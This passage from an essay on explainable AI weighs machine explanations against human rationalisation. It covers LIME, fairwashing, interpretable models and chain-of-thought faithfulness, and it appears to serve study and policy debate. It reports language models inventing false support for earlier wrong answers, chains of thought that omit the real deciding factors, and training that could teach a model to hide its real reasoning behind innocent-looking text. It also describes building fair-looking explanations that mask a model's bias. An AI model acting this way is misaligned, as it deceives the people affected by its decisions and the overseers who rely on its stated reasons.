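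These results support Peters, because they show that an explanation can start out false and still guide people later. But they also show that the effect works just as well when someone else has planted the opinion. The participants partly lost a view they had held and gained one an experimenter had picked for them. A campaigner could use the same effect by getting voters to defend a position they never took. The participants also didn't get the benefit Cushman describes, because an answer chosen by an experimenter contains no hidden wisdom about what they should want.

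The experiments also mostly asked about the same faces and issues again, so they tested whether people stick to their choices more than whether they stick to their reasons. If Peters's account is right, a man who says he chose a woman for her dark hair should favour dark hair in new pairs too. The closest evidence for this is that the Swedish voters' intentions shifted after they had defended altered answers on particular issues.

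### Whether a stated reason binds a language model

Peters's objection to explanation tools doesn't apply directly to a language model that explains itself, because the model's explanation becomes part of the text it processes next. If a model writes that an applicant has too little experience, that sentence can influence its verdict on the next applicant in the same conversation.

Earlier statements can also lead a model into error. In 2023 Muru Zhang and colleagues gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 questions that the models often answered wrongly in their first few words. The models then supported the wrong answer with further false claims. When the researchers presented those claims separately, GPT-4 identified 87% of them as mistakes and ChatGPT 67%. The models could evidently reject most of these claims, but produced them anyway to fit an answer they had already given.

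In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran, Banaji and colleagues (2025) used a version of the induced compliance experiment to test whether the opinions of OpenAI's GPT-4o also shift to fit what it has written. They had it write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or on a neutral subject, then told it to ignore the essay and rate Putin from its broad knowledge of the world. In the second of their two studies, which had 900 runs, they told GPT-4o in some runs which essay to write. In others, they told it that it could choose freely, but that one kind of essay would be more useful.

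| Essay | Rating after an instruction | Rating after a "free choice" |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Neutral | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

The ratings are in standard deviations, with 0 as the average across all runs. GPT-4o rated Putin much more favourably after writing in his favour and much less favourably after writing against him, and both shifts were larger when the prompt offered a choice. Lehr and colleagues acknowledge that favourable text may make further favourable text more likely, but argue that this can't explain why offering a choice mattered. They conclude that GPT-4o has something that functions like a human sense of self. They also had another model rate the essays, and differences in quality did not explain the result.

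Cummins and colleagues reject this conclusion in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*. They argue that seemingly irrelevant features of a prompt can have extreme effects on a model's responses, so we need not suppose the model has anything like a self. In their *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr and colleagues say they claimed only that GPT-4o mimics human dissonance, not that it is sentient, and they present new data against the critics' explanation.

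The critics' interpretation seems more likely, partly because of the replication by Vaidis and colleagues. If the offer of a choice makes little difference to people, it is odd to treat GPT-4o's sensitivity to it as a sign of a humanlike self. GPT-4o's training text presumably included many accounts of the textbook result, and the model may have reproduced the pattern they describe. The very large effects are also less impressive than they look, because researchers measure such effects against how much the answers vary, and repeated answers from one model probably vary much less than the opinions of hundreds of different people.

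More recent work suggests that these shifts depend on how researchers set up the model. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) describes simulated people, run by language models, in three classic experiments, including Festinger and Carlsmith's. Those built around theories of attitude change showed the expected shifts, while those with a minimal design did not change their attitudes in any of the experiments. *AI Through the Human Lens* (2025) found that GPT-4o and several other models contradicted themselves and produced lengthy rationalisations when given conflicting prompts.

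None of this directly tests the regulative effect, because an essay written on request does not explain a decision the writer has made. A better test would have a model reject an applicant with two years' experience, give its reason, and then judge a second applicant with the same experience. If the stated reason constrains the model's later decisions, the model should reject the second applicant more often than it would in a new conversation. Researchers could also secretly edit the first explanation to cite missing references instead. If the model then became stricter about references, it would be following whatever reason was in the text, much as people defend a photograph they did not choose.

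The effect would normally end with the conversation. A manager remembers what he told his colleague on Monday, and the colleague may remember it too. A language model starts each new conversation without the text of the last one, unless the software saves notes or someone copies it across. An employer who screens each applicant in a separate conversation therefore can't assume that the reason given for one rejection will affect the next. Peters warns that people are likely to trust a machine's reasons too much, because they are used to people who feel bound by what they say. The employer could save the reason and include it in every later conversation, but then the employer would be the one holding the model to it.

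An invented reason can have a longer-lasting effect if a model is trained on it. In 2022 Eric Zelikman and colleagues trained a fairly small language model on its own explanations of common-sense questions, keeping only those that led to the right answer. When the model got a question wrong, they gave it the right answer and had it write an explanation that led there, which they called "rationalization". The trained model answered 72.5% of test questions correctly, compared with 68.8% for a version trained without that step. So a machine can benefit from reasons invented after the fact, much as people can when they work out why the ball costs 5 cents in the bat-and-ball problem. But the method worked because the researchers already knew the right answers. An employer doesn't have a list of which job applicants are the right ones to hire, and a model trained on explanations of past rejections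 could learn to repeat whatever bias led to those rejections.

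## The case for holding machines to the human standard

If people often misstate their reasons and we still let them make important decisions, it may be unfair to demand more of machines. Norvig made this comparison informally in 2017. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, turned it into an argument about what the law should require. They support a right to an explanation of automated decisions, but think many proposals ask for the wrong kind of explanation because their authors overestimate how transparent people are. Their equal opacity argument runs roughly as follows.

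1. When people make important decisions, we accept the reasons they state and don't ask for an account of the mental process behind them.
2. Those reasons often fail to reveal that process, and sometimes misrepresent it.
3. Machines can give explanations that reveal at least as much about their decisions as people's stated reasons reveal about theirs.
4. How transparent a decision should be depends on what is at stake, and not on whether a person or a machine makes it.

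Conclusion: we should not require machines to be more transparent than people who make the same decisions.

Some of the evidence about people comes from the courts, where one might expect people to give especially good reasons. A judge who has already settled on a fair outcome may search the precedents until one supports it. Appeal courts rarely overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was believable, because the trial judge saw the witness in person. Prejudicial news coverage also seems to influence judges about as much as it influences jurors.

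Groups might do better than individuals, since members of a committee have to justify their views to each other. Zerilli and colleagues doubt that groups insist on good reasons. They cite a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which people were more willing to let someone jump the queue for a photocopier if the person added "because I have to make copies". But this empty reason worked only when the person wanted to copy a few pages, so the experiment tells us little about a hiring panel.

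Zerilli and colleagues also consider differences that might justify stricter rules for machines. They would apply a stricter standard to any decision-maker with wide reach, whether a program that can decide millions of cases or a supreme court whose ruling can bind a whole country. They do not think stricter rules are justified because programs cannot be fined or imprisoned, since in their view penalties exist to restrain bad motives, which programs lack. They do not discuss the regulative effect, through which people's stated reasons influence their later decisions even when they originally made those reasons up.

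### Two other comparisons of people and machines

Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, reaches a similar view from research on animal minds. Psychologists have sometimes tested children on a caregiver's lap and chimpanzees with strangers behind a plastic screen, then concluded that the children were cleverer. Buckner blames "anthropofabulation", the habit of measuring other creatures against an inflated picture of human ability, and thinks critics of neural networks have the same habit. For example, when researchers search for the image that most strongly activates one unit in an image-recognition network, they can find creatures that look like a cross between a pig and a snail, which makes the network seem alien. The same method produced equally strange images when researchers used it on a neuron in a live monkey.

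Buckner separates the causes of a decision from its justification, much as this account separates actual reasons from justifying reasons. He cites split-brain patients and choice blindness to show that people's justifications need not reveal the causes of their decisions. He concludes that neural networks have no fundamental interpretability problem that human minds don't share. But he adds that we may have good reasons to demand more from machines than from people. He therefore supports the equal opacity argument's claims about people without accepting its conclusion.

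*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposes that an AI system should give reasons for its outputs, that its users should be able to understand them, that the reasons should correctly reflect how the system reached the output, and that the system should work only within the limits of its knowledge. The report also assesses how well people meet these principles, a comparison included as a baseline in an earlier draft (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2020). According to Nextgov's *NIST Releases Core Principles to Judge 'Explainable AI'* (2020), the draft called people's explanations of their own judgements "largely unreliable". NIST still kept accuracy as a principle for machines, and suggested using the human results to develop benchmarks.

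### Explaining a machine by its beliefs and goals

Zerilli and colleagues also propose a form for machine explanations, which they take from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what a chess computer will do. One could calculate the flow of electricity through its circuits (the physical stance), study its program (the design stance), or treat it as a player who knows the rules and wants to win, and ask what such a player would do (the intentional stance). The intentional stance is by far the easiest. It can narrow twenty or thirty legal moves to about four, though it won't always pick out the exact move.

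People explain themselves from the intentional stance, in terms of their beliefs and goals. A woman says she stayed in on Saturday because she overspent last week and is saving for a house, and people accept this without asking what happened in her brain. Zerilli and colleagues think machines should give similar explanations. They borrow examples about car insurance from a 2018 study by Reuben Binns and colleagues of how just people think algorithmic decisions are. A customer might learn which facts about her driving raised her predicted risk, or that she would have got the cheapest rate if she had done no more than 10% of her driving at night.

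Zerilli argues in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that an explanation of a machine's decision is good enough when it is short enough to understand and lets people predict the system's outputs, including in new cases, much better than chance. Zerilli would accept predictions as accurate as those we can make from the reasons people give for their decisions. The explanation does not have to describe the calculation inside the system.

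Suppose a network rates prisoners who are up for parole. It has learned to rate prisoners as high risk if they are over 21 and their offence scores above 8 out of 10 for seriousness, and as low risk otherwise. Anyone who knows this rule can predict that an 18-year-old with a first offence of seriousness 7 will get a low rating, and can judge whether the rule is reasonable. If the network instead associated Hispanic heritage with crime, a prisoner who knew this could challenge the rating without knowing anything else about how the network works.

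Post hoc explanation tools can sometimes supply this kind of information. In 2016 Marco Ribeiro and colleagues used one to show that an image classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Zerilli points out that knowing this is enough to reject the classifier's reason, since snow is not a feature of wolves.

An explanation can predict decisions well and still give the wrong reason. Suppose a hiring model rejects everyone with a foreign name and accepts everyone else. Of 100 applicants, 50 have foreign names. Forty of those 50 have less than three years' experience, compared with 10 of the other 50. If the employer says the model rejects people with less than three years' experience, that explanation correctly predicts 80 of the 100 decisions, even though experience played no part in any of them. It fails only for the ten experienced applicants with foreign names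 and the ten inexperienced applicants without them, and those are the cases that would reveal the bias.

Researchers could make Zerilli's test strict enough to catch this by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the name or only in the experience, and checking whether the explanation predicts the decisions. The false explanation would fail badly, while one that passed would identify an actual reason. With this stricter test, Zerilli would disagree much less with those who want machines to give their actual reasons, although he still wouldn't require a description of the internal calculation.

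The human benchmark may also be higher than Zerilli expects. He says it may be impossible to measure how faithfully people's reasons reflect their motives. Morris and colleagues have since measured something close to this, and found that people choosing homes were mostly right about what they had weighed. A machine held to that standard would have to give its reasons fairly accurately. Zerilli argues that machines should do at least as well as people because they are simpler than brains and not sophisticated enough to have deceptive motives. He was writing about networks that learn to classify cases from labelled examples. His assumption is much less safe for a language model, which has learned from a vast amount of human writing, including people's excuses.

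### A program that explains itself like a player

In *Rationalization* (2017), Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology built a system to explain a program's moves as a person would, whether or not the explanation matches how the program chose them. They reasoned that people who lack access to their reasons make up plausible ones, and that we accept that these give some insight into another person's mind.

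They used the arcade game *Frogger*, in which a frog crosses a busy road and then jumps between logs to cross a river. A program can learn this game by trial and error, estimating how much reward each possible move will bring and choosing the one with the highest estimate. Explaining a move by saying that it had the highest estimate is accurate but unhelpful.

The researchers therefore asked 12 people to think aloud while they played, and then to match their own remarks to their moves, which produced 225 pairs. They used these pairs to write rules for producing similar sentences in similar situations, and then used the sentences to train a second network, of a kind common in machine translation at the time. Its input was the board before a move, the move and the board afterwards, and its output was an English sentence.

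On examples held back from training, between 69% and 80% of the network's sentences matched the rule for that situation. Always using the most common rule would have been right at most 20% of the time. *Frogger* players would probably find such sentences sensible, but the test did not check whether the sentences gave the program's reasons. *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) describes this work as producing "accurate rationales", but "accurate" here means only that the sentences matched the rules.

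Next, 53 people imagined that they were trapped in a protective dome and depended on robots to fetch their food. They watched three robots make identical moves. One gave explanations from the trained network, one announced its moves with sentences such as "I will move right", and one displayed its numbers. When ranking the robots for satisfaction, participants most often put the one that gave explanations first and the one that displayed numbers last. One participant felt able to get into the explaining robot's mind, although its sentences were modelled on what human players had been thinking.

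Buckner notes that people liked the explanations less the more causally accurate they were. This is true of the three robots, but an announcement explains nothing and most people can't interpret a list of estimated rewards. Nobody was offered a true explanation in plain English, so the experiment can't show that people prefer invented ones.

In *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues trained a new version directly on more than 2,000 explanations from 60 players. The game paused for ten seconds after each move so the player could explain it aloud. One version of the network received only the seven-by-seven patch of the board around the frog and gave short explanations, such as that the frog went forward because nothing was in its way. The other received the whole board and tended to give longer explanations that seemed to involve planning. When asked which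 kind gave them more confidence in the frog's abilities, 48 people chose the whole-board explanations and 15 chose the others. Most also preferred the whole-board explanations from a robot that had made a mistake or done something unexpected.

A program can learn to play *Frogger* well from a limited view like the smaller patch, so the more popular explanations could mention things that such a program never took into account. The moves people watched in the experiment came from human players, which means there was no machine decision to check the explanations against.

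Ehsan and his co-authors acknowledge this trade-off. They wrote in 2017 that rationalisations "need not accurately reflect the true decision-making process". In 2019 they switched to the word "rationale", partly because "rationalization" can suggest making excuses. They also wanted to find out how inaccurate the explanations could become before people lost confidence in the robot. Both papers recommend adding other kinds of explanation when people need more depth.

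The same method would be riskier in hiring. If an employer trained a network on managers' explanations of past rejections, the network would learn to cite limited experience wherever a manager would have done so, including cases where the manager was wrong about his own reasons. Applicants might still find these explanations satisfying.

### Arguments for a double standard

In 2022 the philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh gave two arguments for sometimes asking more of machines than of people. One starts from the 2018 crash of a Boeing 737 Max in Indonesia, which killed 189 people. Software that adjusted the plane's angle relied heavily on a single sensor. When that sensor failed and wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, the software pushed the nose down. We could explain this from the intentional stance by saying that the software believed the nose was too high and wanted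 to lower it. But that explanation leaves out the dependence on one sensor, which is the fact about the software's design that engineers most needed to know.

Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that people's behaviour sometimes needs a similar explanation, as when a neurological disorder makes someone swear involuntarily. But we can rarely explain a decision by the wiring of a brain, whereas we can often examine and change software. They conclude that we bear more responsibility for what software does and should hold it to a higher standard.

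Zerilli agrees that engineers need to understand a system's design to fix it. His claim is about what people need to know to judge whether a particular decision was justified, and the example is less convincing on that point. Suppose a hiring program misreads a date, calculates that an applicant has six months' experience, and rejects her for that reason. She can correct the mistake once she knows what figure the program used, even if she never learns why it misread the date. The employer does need to know why, because otherwise the program will make the same mistake with other applicants.

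The other argument is that some networks have no beliefs we can put into words. Günther and Kasirzadeh imagine a network that uses 1,200 pixels to decide whether a picture contains a dog. Somewhere inside, it might calculate

x₁⁷ × (1 / x₂³) × x₄ × ∛x₅

where each x is a number for the colour of one pixel. No ordinary belief about dogs corresponds to this quantity. A post hoc explanation tool might offer a readable approximation, but they say we couldn't check whether it was faithful to something we don't understand.

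This argument assumes that a belief must match something the network calculates, which Dennett and Zerilli deny. For them, a network has a belief if treating it as having that belief predicts what it does. We can test whether it takes floppy ears as a sign of a dog by changing the ears in a few thousand pictures and seeing whether its answers change, without understanding the formula. Günther and Kasirzadeh are right about any network whose outputs no short description can predict. But such a network would also fail Zerilli's test, so he too would have to ask for something more. A rejected job applicant would learn little from its formula either, so it might be sensible not to use that network for hiring.

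### Familiar and unfamiliar opacity

Hill raises a more damaging objection in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*. He grants that machines are at least as transparent as people, but denies that this makes it safe to treat them alike. He argues that the hidden processes behind human decisions evolved slowly, work in much the same way in everyone and are relatively safe, while those behind machine decisions change quickly and vary with each system's data, design and goals.

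Hill's extreme example comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagined an AI that turns the universe into paper clips because of how it pursues its instructions. No person would decide to do that, however little people know about their own minds. Hill's more ordinary worry is that people are racist in fairly predictable ways, but an AI system might find new ways to discriminate and to hide it. Plausible explanations would make matters worse by hiding what should alarm us.

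Hill is too generous to people when he calls their hidden processes safe, given how much discrimination they have produced. But his point about predictability holds. Employers know that an accent or a foreign name may sway a manager, so they can remove names from applications, and a tribunal knows what to look for. A model might mark applicants down for the layout of their CV or a word in their list of hobbies, and nobody would think to check. Hill accepts that this difference might disappear if there were only one kind of AI, it changed as slowly as people do, and we had watched it for a long time. Developers currently replace their models too often for anyone to understand them that well.

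Defenders of the equal opacity argument can accept this and still apply one standard to everyone. For high-stakes decisions, Zerilli and colleagues already want regular independent checks on how well the decision-maker performs, whether it is a person or a machine. The common standard could be that we need good grounds for trusting any decision-maker. Long experience of people gives us some grounds for trusting the manager, but the employer would have to test a new model to provide them. The model would face more scrutiny, but only because we know less about it. Hill would probably agree, since he says that we shouldn't trust a new and equally varied kind of human either. The remaining dispute is whether the extra scrutiny should involve better explanations or more testing.

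Researchers whose work is described in The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, favour judging algorithms by their record. They argue that holding algorithms to stricter standards of transparency than people may harm society if the algorithms are more accurate. Much depends, according to the magazine, on clear evidence of that accuracy, which is hard to get in hiring because an employer never finds out how well the rejected applicants would have done. Zerilli and colleagues, by contrast, think a stricter standard would probably be justified if machines became much more accurate and less biased than people, because regulation should then get the best performance from them.

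Another defence is that an explanation can be inaccurate and still help people understand. *Understanding Idealization and Explainable AI* points out that scientific models often misrepresent what they describe, yet give genuine understanding of it. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) similarly argues that approximate explanations of AI systems can give justified understanding within limits. But a physicist who ignores air resistance knows roughly when it will matter and can then include it. An applicant who hears only about her experience doesn't know that the explanation has left out her name, which may have been the deciding factor.

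Defenders could also drop the comparison with people. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, argue that an algorithm should be able to help people understand why its decision is correct. They think this serves fairness, trust and the ability to contest decisions better than transparency does. If the employer tells the applicant that the job requires three years' experience and she has two, she can check both facts and dispute whether the requirement is sensible. But the justification could be sound even if the same model had accepted someone else with two years' experience the week before. To find out whether the model treated them alike, she would need to know what made the difference, or see how it decides other applications like hers.

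## The case for requiring machines to give their actual reasons

Some computer scientists and lawyers think that a machine's explanation must be faithful to how it reached its decision, and that a sound justification isn't enough. This is partly because people act on explanations. A job applicant who is told that she lacked experience may spend another year in the trade before applying again, or decide that she has no grounds for complaint. If the machine actually rejected her because of her name, the extra year won't fix the problem, and she does have grounds for complaint.

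### How LIME explains a decision

Much of the argument concerns post hoc explanation tools. One of the best known is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), and which caught the image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow. LIME doesn't look inside the model. It makes many altered copies of a single case, runs the model on each copy, and then looks for a simple formula that gives roughly the same outputs. It picks the formula g that makes this total as small as possible:

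Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Here z is an altered copy, f(z) is the model's output for it, and g(z) is the formula's output. The weight π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original. The user also limits how many details the formula may include, to keep it readable.

Suppose a hiring model gives each application a rejection score between 0 and 1, and the employer turns down anyone who scores above 0.6. The model has learned from past decisions to give people with local names 0.5 whatever their experience, and people with foreign names 0.9 if they have little experience but 0 if they have a lot. One applicant has a foreign name and only two years' experience, so she scores 0.9 and is turned down. Changing her name, her experience, both or neither gives four versions of her application. Each change from the real application halves a version's weight.

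| Version of the application | Weight | Model's score | Formula's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign name, little experience (hers) | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Local name, little experience | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Foreign name, much experience | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Local name, much experience | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The formula that fits best is

score = 0.1 + (0.1 × foreign name) + (0.6 × little experience)

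where each detail counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if it isn't. LIME would report that her experience mattered six times as much as her name. According to the formula, she would have scored 0.7 with a local name and still lost the job. The model would in fact have given her 0.5, and she would have got it. Her name was an actual reason for the rejection, and the explanation makes it look trivial.

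The formula can only add up separate contributions, so it can't represent how the effect of a name depends on experience. It averages the harm that a foreign name did her with the help it would have given someone more experienced. The result also depends on how much each change cuts the weight, which somebody has to choose. If each change had cut the weight to a tenth instead of a half, the number for her name would have been about 0.32, and the formula would have correctly predicted that a local name would get her the job. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies several sources of uncertainty like these in LIME's explanations.

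Ribeiro and his co-authors acknowledged that if a model behaves very irregularly even close to the case in question, there may be no faithful explanation for LIME to find. They suggested measuring how well the formula fits and telling the user. An employer who did this here would see that the fit is poor, but an applicant who receives only the two numbers would not.

LIME can still be very useful to developers. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a program that sorted online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with religion. A developer can test that explanation by removing the headers and seeing what happens. A rejected applicant can't test what LIME reports, so its accuracy matters much more to her.

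### Models that need no explaining

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would give up such tools altogether for high-stakes decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she points out that an explanation can't match an opaque model completely, because then it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that matches in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the people who receive it don't know which ones.

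Rudin's example of an explanation that may cite the wrong factors concerns COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether someone will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a formula that included race, and accused the program of depending on race. Rudin thinks COMPAS may not use race, and that its apparent dependence on race could come from age and criminal record, which are correlated with race. An unfaithful explanation can therefore lead people to wrongly accuse a model as well as wrongly clear it.

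Rudin proposes using models that people can read instead. One such model predicts that someone will be arrested within two years if he is a man aged 18 to 20, if the person is 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or if the person has more than three previous offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. An algorithm found these rules in data from Broward County in Florida, where they were about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Anyone can see that the rules count youth against people, and can object. Using fewer factors also leaves less room for clerical error. She calculates that if staff mistype 1% of the entries for COMPAS, more than half of the forms will contain a mistake.

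Rudin disputes the common belief that simple models are less accurate. She argues that they are often as accurate as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful items such as age or debts. This matters because a readable model would be hard to justify if it kept more harmless people in prison. When she helped to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the competing algorithms differed in performance by 1% at most. Being able to read the models helped the team more, because it exposed errors in the data. She had yet to come across a high-stakes problem that needed an opaque model. She therefore suggests that the law could forbid opaque models wherever an equally accurate readable one exists, or at least make sellers report how accurate a readable one would be.

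This reply works for an employer whose application form has ten boxes to fill in, but not for one who wants a program to read covering letters, which takes a language model. Researchers have built language models with more readable internals, but according to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), these would have to be far larger than ordinary models to perform as well, which is impractical at present.

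### Insincere by design

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, describe explanations from LIME and similar tools as insincere by design, because the tools are designed to find a story that fits a decision after the fact, whether or not the decision was made that way. Babic and Cohen don't mean that the software intends to deceive anyone.

Babic and Cohen compare the tools to a court clerk. A prisoner asks why the judge denied him parole, and the clerk, who doesn't know, looks through that morning's cases. Everyone who got parole happens to have earned a high school equivalency diploma in prison, so the clerk tells the prisoner he was denied because he doesn't have one. The prisoner may now study for a diploma that will make no difference. Babic and Cohen would prefer the clerk to say that nobody knows why the judge decided as she did, but that the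 decision is defensible on several grounds, including the missing diploma. The present account calls this honest justification.

In another of Babic and Cohen's examples, an imaginary law school selects students with a neural network and explains its decisions with a straight-line approximation. An applicant with a near-perfect test score of 175 would conclude from the approximation that she needs a grade average of about 3.0, but she would actually need at least 3.4 to be admitted. Babic and Cohen concede that a readable model would be less accurate than the network, misclassifying nine of their 150 made-up applicants instead of six.

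They also find it suspicious that LIME gives different applicants different formulas. The difference alone is little evidence of insincerity, because a school can truthfully tell one applicant that her grades were too low and another that his test score was. The explanations are insincere only if they conflict, as they do in the law school example, where the formula given for one student's rejection would have admitted another student the network rejected.

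Some legal scholars reply that a decision needs only a legitimate reason, even if that reason isn't the one that produced it. Babic and Cohen answer with the example of a judge who gives Black defendants longer sentences and always cites their lack of remorse. Lack of remorse may be a good reason, but the judge never holds it against white defendants. Each sentence looks justified on its own, and the discrimination appears only when someone compares the sentences given to Black and white defendants.

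Judges don't have to prove what moved them. Babic and Cohen think this is reasonable because judges often can't know, and nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. They argue that a machine can give its actual reasons, so we should require it to. But people know their reasons better than this suggests. The choosers studied by Morris and colleagues knew well what they had weighed. Also, only some machines can do what Babic and Cohen ask. A short list of rules can, but a large network may be no more able to than a judge, so their argument is really about which machines to use. Babic and Cohen tentatively support banning opaque models where democratic freedoms or fair procedures are at stake, but not everywhere.

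### A fair-looking explanation for a biased model

A company might also choose a false explanation on purpose. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, wrote a program that takes a biased model and searches for short lists of rules that imitate it while looking fairer. It scores each list by

(1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λ × length

and looks for low scores. Disagreement is how often the list and the model give different answers. Unfairness is the gap between two groups in how often they get the favourable prediction. Raising β makes the search give more weight to looking fair, and raising λ makes it prefer shorter lists.

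The researchers tried this on a model that uses American census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, and on another that predicts reoffending. The first favoured men and the second favoured white people.

| Model | Its unfairness | Unfairness of the best rule list | Agreement with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.13 | 0.058 | 91% |
| Reoffending | 0.17 | 0.080 | 75% |

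An auditor might well notice that the second list gives the wrong answer a quarter of the time. The first list is more worrying because it would easily pass Zerilli's test of predicting a system's outputs much better than chance, yet it hides more than half of the gap between men and women.

Deceiving one person at a time was even easier. The researchers took 2,634 women whom the income model had marked as low earners and whose part of the data showed bias. For each woman, they found a list of rules that gave the same answer as the model and treated men and women in similar circumstances exactly alike.

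Aïvodji and colleagues call this "rationalization", but a company that did it deliberately would be lying. They had hoped auditors might catch the fair-looking explanations because these fitted new cases slightly less well. A follow-up by Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, makes detection less likely, since the explanations also worked for people outside the original group and even for other models.

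### Chains of thought as explanations

A language model that writes out its reasoning needs no second program to explain it, and many researchers treat the chain of thought as the explanation. Barez and colleagues argue in the November 2026 version of their paper that researchers should check the chain of thought before doing so, and they set out four conditions for a faithful explanation.

Suppose a model writes that the job requires three years' experience, that the applicant has two, and that she should therefore be rejected. First, each step must be causally relevant. If the model would still reject her after "two" was changed to "four", that step did not affect the decision. Second, the conclusion must depend on the steps, not on something else such as her name. Third, the reasoning must disclose every factor that was critical to the result. It needn't describe every calculation, and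 Barez and colleagues accept that a simplified account can still give real understanding. Fourth, the reasoning must be sound by the standards of the task, such as logic or law.

The last condition, soundness, doesn't belong with the others. If the model miscounts the applicant's experience as six months, rejects her for having too little and gives that as its reason, its explanation is faithful even though its reasoning is bad. Barez and colleagues partly acknowledge this, since they say that soundness isn't strictly required, but they still list it among the conditions that are jointly necessary. It is better to treat soundness as a test of whether the decision was justified.

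A survey of how much researchers rely on chains of thought used GPT-4o to sort 1,000 papers on the subject, from April 2024 to June 2025, by the claims they made. In 21.7% of them, the method or the safety argument would fail if the chain of thought were not a true account of the model's reasoning. This was the case for 14 of 35 papers on medicine, 14 of 37 on autonomous vehicles and robots, and 3 of 13 on law and finance. These fields had few papers each, and all the papers surveyed are now at least 18 months old, although the overall share did not fall over the period. The survey did not test whether researchers are right to trust chains of thought, but many experiments on the models themselves have found reasoning that leaves out what decided the answer.

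### Why ask more of machines than of people?

Barez and colleagues accept that people rationalise too, but they give three reasons for asking more of machines than we normally ask of each other.

One argument for holding machines to a stricter standard than people is that we can check what people say in important matters against documents and other evidence, but we often rely on a model's chain of thought without any such check. This is a bad habit more than a difference between people and machines. In some ways a model is easier to test than a manager. An auditor can submit the same file to a model a thousand times with different names, but a manager can't forget the applicant he met and judge her afresh. The argument supports checking what models write, which Barez and colleagues also want, but it supports checking what managers say just as much.

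Another reason is that training can teach a model, even by accident, to keep its stated reasoning apart from its real reasoning, which people don't normally learn to do. If developers penalise a model whenever its written reasoning looks bad, it may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning and behave as before. People do get some training of this kind, such as when a company teaches its managers which grounds for rejection will stand up before a tribunal. But a developer can reward a model for its explanations over a vast number of examples, and can't easily tell whether the model has become more honest or its explanations just look better. This is the most convincing of the three reasons. It also undermines Zerilli's assumption that machines are too simple to have deceptive motives, because a model can learn to give misleading explanations without such a motive if they earn reward.

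The remaining reason is that faithful explanations are a realistic goal for models, because we are allowed to inspect their internal computation, which we are not allowed to do with people's minds. But permission to inspect the computation doesn't ensure that we can understand it. Barez and colleagues themselves say that the most detailed inspection methods scale poorly, that less demanding ones give only a rough picture, and that even experts can find the results hard to interpret. Most employers also rent their language models from a developer and have no access to the internal computation. Progress in interpretability research would strengthen the argument, but for now it justifies demanding that developers keep working on the problem more than demanding faithful explanations from everyone who uses a model.

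### What European law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions made by a machine alone that have legal or similarly serious effects. Where the regulation allows such decisions, other articles entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this was a right to an explanation. Rudin noted that even if it was, nobody knew whether the explanation had to be faithful to the model, and Aïvodji and colleagues warned that dishonest companies could exploit that uncertainty.

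A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit check. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be.

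An employer therefore can't satisfy the GDPR with a reason that merely justifies the decision. With its suggestion, the court comes close to asking for the actual reason, but it leaves some room for evasion because several changes might each have altered the result. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a bank that favours one demographic group. The bank could tell a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan with twice the income, without mentioning that she would also have got it as a member of the favoured group.

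The GDPR right covers decisions that a machine makes alone, or scores that a human decision-maker relies on heavily. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act goes further by covering decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, even if a person makes the final choice. Anyone seriously harmed by such a decision can ask the organisation to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The system's role is a matter of fact, so an employer can't lawfully invent one. "Main elements" is vaguer, and an employer might argue that the experience requirement was one of them whether or not it influenced the model. A clearer Canadian bill of 2022, which lapsed before becoming law, would have required the "principal factors that led to the prediction", as Babic and Cohen note.

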